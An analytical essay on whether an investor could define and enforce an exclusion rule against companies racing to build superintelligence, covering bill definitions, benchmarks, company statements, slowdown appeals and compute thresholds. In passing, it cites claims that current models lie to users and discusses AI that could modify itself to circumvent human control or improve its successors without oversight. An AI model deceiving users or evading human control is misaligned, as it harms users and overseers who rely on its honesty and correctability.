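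Even the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, did not keep to this wording. Its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, dropped "significantly" and lowered "essentially all" to "most". Nolan (2025), reporting the launch for Fortune in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, wrote of outperforming "the entirety of humanity". Nolan's version reads like the press release but sets a much higher bar, because a system could outperform every individual chemist and still not outperform the chemical industry as a whole.

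Policy researchers define superintelligence in similar terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Taken literally, "all" would let a company avoid exclusion if its system were bad at a single task, such as guessing which jokes a particular family will find funny. "Nearly" and "essentially" prevent that, but the assessor then has to decide how many failures to allow.

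### Definitions in American bills

Legislators have had more reason to be careful, because a court might have to apply their words. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, requires three characteristics together:

- the AI can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives;
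- it can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks;
- it can potentially modify its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

An assessor could test whether a system can work autonomously for long stretches. The clause on self-modification is much harder to apply, because almost any system that writes good software could "potentially" do something that "could plausibly" get around its controls. The bill also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to have all three characteristics, so the assessor would have to try the modifications. However, a system that surpassed every living scientist but only answered questions and couldn't alter itself might fall outside the definition.

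This is workable in the bill because it doesn't ban superintelligence. The bill places duties on developers of "advanced" systems, which it identifies by training compute, and uses the definition only to specify what a government testing programme should look out for. Drafters also disagree on vocabulary. Another Senate bill, S. 2604, classes AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" as artificial general intelligence rather than superintelligence, according to the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that reproduces legislation.

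Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. On 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, applied the word to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The summary's wording is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so if Brockman was right, it arguably covered a product that had just gone on sale.

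When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, the definition had changed to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system that only equals people no longer qualifies. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, and the later one adds AI capable of destroying it. The system must be able to "plan and execute" this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Assessors cannot observe that ability directly without a catastrophe, so they would have to test hacking, biology and persuasion separately and judge whether the results add up to it. Still, this part of the definition comes closest to the reason people object to superintelligence, and it would cover a system that could engineer a pandemic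 even if it was poor at unrelated tasks.

The table applies three of these wordings to hypothetical systems. The answers assume that tasks and domains are equivalent and that only the last system could cause a catastrophe.

| Invented system | "Significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" | Outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks" | Exceeds humans "across most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity |
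|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the average adult at 95 per cent of tasks, but never the best specialist | No | No | Yes, if "human" means the average adult |
| Beats every human at 60 per cent of tasks and does badly at the rest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beats every human at 99 per cent of tasks, by a small margin | Depends on "significantly" | Yes | Yes |
| Does only biology, and could design a pandemic that kills everyone | No | No | Yes |

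In an exclusion rule, each of the three wordings would produce a different list, and two of them would leave assessors arguing over a single word.

A criterion would have to include its own definition of superintelligence, because ordinary usage won't settle the term's meaning either. Common Dreams reports that President Trump has directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so American official documents may soon apply the term to software as ordinary as spam filters.

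### Excluding a product that does not exist yet

Even with an agreed definition, a rule against producing superintelligence would have no effect until a company had succeeded, and excluding the company would then take more time. In the Caterpillar case, almost eight weeks passed between the recommendation and the announcement, on top of the time spent on the investigation. Delay matters little with tobacco, because a fund that sells a cigarette maker a year late has only collected an extra year of unwanted dividends. But Scher and colleagues consider misaligned superintelligence, meaning a system whose goals conflict with ours, an irreversible threat to human existence, and if they are right, selling the shares afterwards would achieve nothing.

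So the rule needs the word "develop", which works for nuclear weapons because people know what such a weapon consists of. Even in 1944, before anyone had exploded an atomic bomb, physicists knew that it would need enough enriched uranium or plutonium, brought together very quickly. A well-informed inspector at Los Alamos could have worked out what the place was for. The Council later had trouble deciding which components were "key", but it always knew that they were parts of a nuclear weapon.

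Superintelligence has no such blueprint. To say that a company is developing it, an assessor must therefore point either to the company's goal or to a precursor that people can already recognise.

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers can test for each of these now. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

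The libertarian magazine's argument has unexpected support from Scher and colleagues, who want superintelligence stopped. They write that current models lie to their users despite their developers' best efforts. If that counts as a capacity to deceive, the precursor rule covers most of the chatbots people use. Yet Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Assessors using these two readings would produce very different lists. A legislature may be willing to stop most of an industry to prevent one future product, but an investor whose rule is that broad is excluding AI developers in general and ought to state that in the rule.

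The precursor to superintelligence that worries people most is AI that improves AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the field has long used AI to improve AI. The author would support laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, but considers that a much narrower risk. OpenAI would benefit from this distinction, but drafters still need it, because a criterion worded as "uses AI to develop AI" would cover any company whose engineers use a coding assistant.

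Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a rule on this precursor that doesn't depend on the word superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his proposal of 30 November 2026 includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. An auditor could easily check the dates, but someone would still have to define "powerful" and say how much help from the model counts as building.

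A precursor rule will probably stop some harmless work, as its better advocates admit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. It sets its limits low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues accept that this means losing some benefits. Norway's fund would find that loss harder to justify because it has a legal duty to seek high returns.

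### How Microsoft and OpenAI tried to define AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI, with billions of dollars at stake, have tried to write a usable definition of AGI, which should be easier to define than superintelligence because people can compare it with themselves. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI, even though OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had. Outsiders could check whether the board had made that declaration, but not whether it was correct.

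In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined AGI financially. OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This definition is much easier for an accountant to check, although "could generate" requires a forecast as well as figures from the accounts. But profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. A company might earn $100 billion by selling advertisements around a mediocre chatbot, and it would earn nothing from a superintelligence it gave away.

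The companies announced in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This removed the conflict of interest and returned the question to what the AI could do. But the announcement did not define AGI for the panel or name its members, so outsiders could check only that a panel had ruled. The verdict also mattered less, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and included models built after AGI.

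OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Anyone with the contract and the accounts can check the end date and the total paid without deciding what counts as AGI. The payments therefore no longer depended on AGI when Brockman suggested in September that Astra might qualify.

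The companies may have wanted predictable payments, so the change doesn't prove that AGI is impossible to define. But they had expensive lawyers, access to the models and a strong incentive to get a definition right, and they still settled on payment terms that don't refer to AGI. The parties to a contract can also renegotiate a definition they dislike, which a company on the fund's exclusion list can't do.

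### Could a benchmark decide?

A benchmark, a standard set of scored problems, looks like the AI equivalent of the coal thresholds. A drafter could exclude any company whose model scores above 90 per cent on a test that today's AI fails. Benchmark results from 2026 show how such a rule would have worked.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and humans can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at release was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

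Both of Astra's scores are genuine. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model receives the problem and keeps track of its work. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. A 90 per cent limit would have excluded OpenAI on one score and cleared it on the other on the same day. A better draft would name the harness, but few drafters would have thought to do so in March.

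Models have also quickly mastered FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them at the test's launch in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Between those results, in June 2026, Epoch reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43 in an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, as it records in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If an investor set a limit on Tier 4 scores without naming the version, a company near that limit could reasonably ask which one applied.

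A drafter could specify the edition and the harness, but a high score still wouldn't establish that a system was superintelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, let alone anything beyond it. Solving unfamiliar games is one kind of cognitive task, and the definitions cover most or nearly all such tasks. More benchmarks would help, but people choose benchmark tasks partly because they are easy to score, which leaves out much of what managers, nurses and diplomats do.

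Benchmarks work better as evidence that a system is *not* superintelligent. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was evidence that no model outperformed humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, since every leading model was failing a test that people pass. By September this argument was much weaker. An investor could use benchmarks to dismiss exaggerated claims if it replaced each benchmark as models mastered it, but it couldn't base an exclusion on benchmarks.

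### Could experts apply a vague definition?

The fund already excludes companies for "severe" environmental damage without a numerical threshold, so the Council has to use its judgement. On this argument, a competent panel matters more than a perfect definition for deciding what counts as superintelligence. American legislators have proposed similar arrangements. The U.S. Senate bill would have the Department of Energy help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar would create a board of experts to advise their new agency.

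This is a good reply to the objection that a criterion must rest on exact measurement, but it is less convincing for superintelligence than for environmental damage. The Council learned to apply "severe" to mines and plantations that already existed, so it could count hectares and compare new cases with old ones. A panel on superintelligence would begin with no positive cases, though it could still judge extreme ones. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Any sensible panel would readily count that system as superintelligence and reject a chatbot from 2019. But Wang also wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", and an investor would need rulings on the systems that come in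 between.

A panel would also need access to the models. The Senate bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) on request, and would fine those who refuse at least $1 million a day. The Council on Ethics can only ask for information, and if a company stays silent about an unreleased model, the Council can infer little about what the model can do.

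Norway's finance ministry could have left the undefined term "autonomous weapons" to the Council in the same way, but chose to wait for governments to agree. It would probably do the same with superintelligence, with better reason, because superintelligence does not yet exist, while some autonomous weapons arguably do.

An investor could introduce a criterion with the Statement's definition, which is clear enough to show companies and the public what the investor objects to. But an assessor can't determine from it which companies to exclude now. If the rule excludes companies that "develop" superintelligence, and the investor doesn't want to exclude every maker of a capable chatbot, the assessor has to establish what each company is trying to build. Several companies have stated this publicly, sometimes using the word "superintelligence".

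## Can a company's own statements show that it is racing?

Critics who accuse a company of racing may mean that it is aiming at superintelligence, trying to get there before anyone else, or accepting lower safety standards to win. These don't always go together. A laboratory could spend thirty years working towards superintelligence without caring who finishes first, and a chatbot maker might rush to beat a rival's release without wanting to build anything beyond chatbots. A rich enough company could also try to be first while testing its models as thoroughly as it would without competitors.

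An assessor would need different evidence for each accusation. One clear statement from a chief executive might establish the aim. To show that a company wants to be first, the assessor would need signs that its timetable depends on its rivals, such as a warning to investors that latecomers will never catch up. Lower standards are the hardest to show because the assessor has to know what the company would otherwise have done. If managers cut planned safety testing from eight weeks to one after a competitor announced a release date, the assessor might learn this from their emails but not from their press release.

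An investor who believes nobody should build superintelligence needs only evidence that a company aims to build it, but one who would trust a careful developer needs to know about the company's safety standards.

### What the companies say they want

The leading developers have all said something in public about their purpose:

- OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was beginning to turn its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".
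- Google DeepMind gives its mission as building AI responsibly "to benefit humanity". In April 2025 it published a post called *Taking a responsible path to AGI*.
- Anthropic, founded in 2021, gives its corporate purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to bring a personal version of it to everyone.
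- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that it was working towards "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people and stay under their control.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, declared in July 2023 that its goal was to "understand the true nature of the universe".
- Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a "starting point" (translated) on the way to a superintelligence that improves itself.

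Nearly all of these companies promise benefits from superintelligence. Wu spoke of solving problems in medicine and energy, much as the American companies do, and Musk has argued that a curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. A rule against building superintelligence for harmful purposes would therefore exclude nobody. It would also fail to address the main objection to the technology, that its makers could lose control of it even if they mean well.

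Good intentions can even be a reason to hurry. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes AI could do this will see each year of delay as lives lost. If they also think their company is more careful than its rivals, they may start to see developing such AI first as a duty. An assessor should therefore not treat a benevolent mission as evidence that a company isn't racing.

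The companies differ more on speed. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be too late for superintelligence. Suleyman's announcement rejected talk of a race to AGI. In March 2023 Anthropic said publicly that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. That April, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. These statements are compatible, since a company can try to lead without helping others to follow, but only the investor document suggests that Anthropic wanted to be first.

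Some companies have also named conditions for stopping. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it, according to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025). Read literally, that would let a company build such a system and keep it in the laboratory. OpenAI extended the condition to building superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that they would rather "never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

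Anthropic's condition for stopping depends on what its leaders believe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Suleyman said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from it. In his letter, Zuckerberg promised to be rigorous about the risks but did not name a point at which Meta would stop.

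Outsiders have no test for whether any of these conditions has been met. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to help, and nobody outside Anthropic can observe whether its leaders have changed their minds.

### A rule based on stated aims

If the fund excluded any company that "has publicly stated an intention to develop superintelligence", two assessors with the same documents would usually agree on which companies to exclude. They would list Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, but Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, could reply that its statements above mention only AI and AGI. The rule would separate companies by vocabulary even though their models compete for the same customers.

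The rule also fails the accountants' test of neutrality, because companies write their own mission statements and so control the evidence that would be used against them. Microsoft would have particular reason to object, because the rule would exclude it for describing humanist superintelligence, which Suleyman presented as a limited and controllable alternative to the kind people fear.

A company could avoid exclusion by renaming its work. In October 2024, Amodei wrote that he found "AGI" an imprecise term and preferred "powerful AI". He was not trying to avoid an exclusion rule, but a company could adopt his term to do so, and Meta could easily rename its Superintelligence Labs. A criterion based on companies' own statements would also exclude a start-up that advertised its calendar app as superintelligence.

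The drafter would also have to decide whose statements count. Lotz (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Axios had reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender free will to AI. The rule could be limited to boards, chief executives and official filings, in which case Amodei's statement would count and the employees' reported views would not.

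How to treat a withdrawn statement is a harder question. If withdrawal ends the exclusion, a company can get off the list with a press release, whereas a coal company has to close or sell mines. If withdrawal doesn't end the exclusion, a company can never get off the list by changing its mind. Either way, lawyers at other companies would advise their executives to stop making such statements, and investors would lose some of their most useful information about what these companies intend.

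### Filings, budgets and team names

A supporter of the rule could reply that assessors can also judge a company's plans from its filings, spending and hiring, not only its mission statement. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange, is a good test of this.

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing describe risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning about what might happen doesn't establish that managers have accepted lower standards. David Hsu of the Wharton School took a harsher view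 in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, describing the offering as a request to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" from a company that admits its safeguards may fall behind.

The business plan is more informative than the warnings. Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who often criticises the company, reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the plan centres on "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. He also takes Anthropic to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, the filing is good evidence that Anthropic is trying not to be overtaken, because it ties the company's research to what competitors do. But he is interpreting a long legal document, and another reader might see an ordinary warning about competition.

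Anthropic's spending is harder to disguise than its wording. It has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It will also pay Musk's SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity under terms that run into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. These sums show that Anthropic expects to need enormous amounts of computing, but not what for, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The SpaceX deal also complicates the idea of a race, because Musk's company builds competing models yet is selling Anthropic capacity it can use to stay ahead of him.

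Team names can mislead, and they are easier to change than budgets. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and in May 2024 it disbanded the team. An assessor who relied on team names would have concluded that OpenAI was losing interest in superintelligence, eight months before Altman announced it as the company's new aim. Hiring is somewhat better evidence, though scientists hired for superintelligence research could instead build better advertising software. Das reports that Meta offered AI scientists extraordinary salaries to join its superintelligence laboratory, and few companies would spend so much just to make a team's name convincing.

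### When a false claim about AI is illegal

Companies would choose their words less freely if they could be punished for false statements. American securities law forbids untrue or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about their use of AI. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in machine-learning models that helped choose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. They alleged that he had advertised the app's purchases as completed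 by AI when workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

Both cases concerned present facts that an investigator could check, such as whether Delphia's models used its clients' data. Courts treat vague optimism, which probably includes a promise to benefit humanity, as "puffery" on which no reasonable investor would rely. A statement of intention is somewhere in between. If Meta told investors that it was building superintelligence when its managers had secretly cancelled the project, someone could sue, but they would need internal documents to prove it.

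The law does even less about companies that say nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission is not enough for a claim under the main anti-fraud rule. Under that rule, a company may not tell half-truths about its AI research, but it can often say nothing about the subject.

The law holds a prospectus to a stricter standard. The issuer is liable for material errors even if it made them innocently, and for leaving out facts that the regulations require. The 1995 law that protects many forecasts from lawsuits doesn't cover IPOs. An investor can therefore rely more on a specific claim in Anthropic's prospectus, such as the amount it must pay Amazon, than on anything in a founder's essay. OpenAI has not gone public, so it has not yet published a prospectus.

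### Does asking for a slower race count as racing?

In September 2026, some of these companies' leaders began calling for a slower race. In his first essay on the subject, dated 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. He linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of frontier developers. Altman agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported "deliberate pacing". President Trump rejected any significant slowdown.

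All of the companies kept developing AI. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting, and Altman said it did not mean "stopping". In the November statements, OpenAI's leaders called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, while Amodei described a pause as infeasible and undesirable. These statements are fairly good evidence that the companies still intend to build extremely capable systems. OpenAI also proposed limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would make little sense if it expected nobody to build superintelligence.

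The essays are much weaker evidence of whether each company wants to be first. Suppose two developers would each prefer that both slow down, but would rather continue at full speed than slow down alone. Both will then keep racing, even if they sincerely ask for an agreement. A company that only wanted to hold back its competitors could publish the same request.

Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called the appeals self-serving because slower development would benefit established companies. He is partly right, since a large company can more easily pay fixed costs such as safety testing. But a limit on the most advanced models would hold back the companies that have them and give their competitors time to catch up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply "agree not to build it".

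Amodei answers that by leading, Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this induces others to do both.

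After about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Most of that year came before Amodei's appeal, so the speed-up is weak evidence that the appeal was hypocritical. METR also warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development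 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The steps a company takes to slow down on its own are better evidence of whether it is racing than the steps it asks its rivals to take. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days for much more capable models. The difference roughly indicates how much extra delay Anthropic will accept only if its competitors have to do the same.

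These concessions are real but small. Anthropic's delay in training will last at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer that works at twice its former speed but loses six weeks of the year still does in that year what used to take it 92 weeks.

Excluding companies for admitting that the race is too fast would discourage them from admitting it. Sparing any company that asked for a slowdown would give every developer a reason to publish an essay asking for one. According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI that December. The Council on Ethics could give these appeals little weight by themselves, as it already does with written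 policies. An assessor with access to Anthropic's training records could check whether the company really waited until January.

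## Which measurable activities could stand in for the goal, and who could check them?

A company's actions are harder to fake than its mission statement. With today's methods, anyone trying to build superintelligence has to train very large models, pay for them, and make each one more capable than the last. Several developers also expect AI to take over much of the research. An investor could therefore set a limit on training compute, spending, measured capability or the share of research that AI does, much as Norway's fund set limits in tonnes and megawatts for coal. These limits would be less direct than the coal limits, because a company could exceed any of the four while only trying to build a better search engine.

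### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute, the number of operations used in training, as the stand-in. To estimate it for a language model, engineers often multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs slightly more than 10^25.

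Those two models would be almost equally good, but only the second exceeds the EU's threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer may contest this presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

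American states set the threshold ten times higher. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies above 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two figures, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits.

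| Rule | Limit on one model's training | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety disclosures and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus a filing that names the developer's main owners |
| Illinois act | 10^26 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Draft agreement, lower limit | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
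| Draft agreement, upper limit | 10^24 | Prohibition |

Only the draft agreement forbids anything. The legislators set their thresholds to decide which companies should write safety documents, whereas an investor would be using the same number to decide which holdings to sell. The choice of number matters because a model can be prohibited under the agreement and still fall below every legal threshold in the table. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which is one such case, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

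Compute has a large advantage over capability because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the law's threshold. A compute criterion could therefore let an investor act before the model exists, which a rule against producing superintelligence would not.

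The rule must also specify which operations count. The American laws count the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. The EU's explanatory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also counts the generation of synthetic data (training material that another model writes). Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 for synthetic data. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 without the synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the developer exceeded a 10^26 limit unless the rule specified the method.

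#### How a fixed limit loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, falling nearly threefold each year. If that continues, after n years a model trained with compute T will be as capable as one trained with T × 3^n at the start. The table shows the results for a limit of 10^26.

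| Years after adoption | Compute that would once have been needed to match a model at the limit | Limit needed to keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

At this rate, a limit becomes ten times looser in about 25 months, so the gap between the European and American thresholds equals roughly two years of progress. But the rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of five to fourteen months for each halving, so a tenfold loosening could take between just under a year and a half and almost four years.

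A drafter could write the right-hand column into the rule and cut the limit by two-thirds every January. The limit would reach 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training, in a little over four years. If a modern AI chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $1.4 million, which a university or a medium-sized software company could pay. A limit that held capability constant would therefore eventually apply to many organisations, and the investor would have to decide whether it objected to all of them.

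Regulators could raise or lower their thresholds. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions both better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since smaller runs become more powerful. But if cheaper hardware makes 10^25 commonplace, the threshold should rise if it is meant to single out the most advanced models. California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on keeping its definition at "the frontier", which also suggests raising it. If an investor's exclusion rule simply refers to whatever legal threshold is in force, officials with a different purpose might loosen it.

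#### Who knows the number?

Developers know how much compute they use, but they mostly don't publish it. California requires their transparency reports to include a model's release date, languages, intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments, but doesn't require them to include its training compute. Even in a chart of notable models, Scher and colleagues could give confident figures for only some of them, because public data are lacking. Public estimates are particularly scarce for the closed models of 2026, whose weights outsiders can't download.

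Without the developer's figures, an analyst has to estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose the analyst knows that a developer has 50,000 chips of the kind described above but not how long it trained its model. Thirty days of training gives about 5 × 10^25 operations, and 120 days gives 2 × 10^26, so a 10^26 limit would exclude the company only if the longer estimate were right. The analyst would also have to guess how many of the chips were answering customers' questions rather than training the model.

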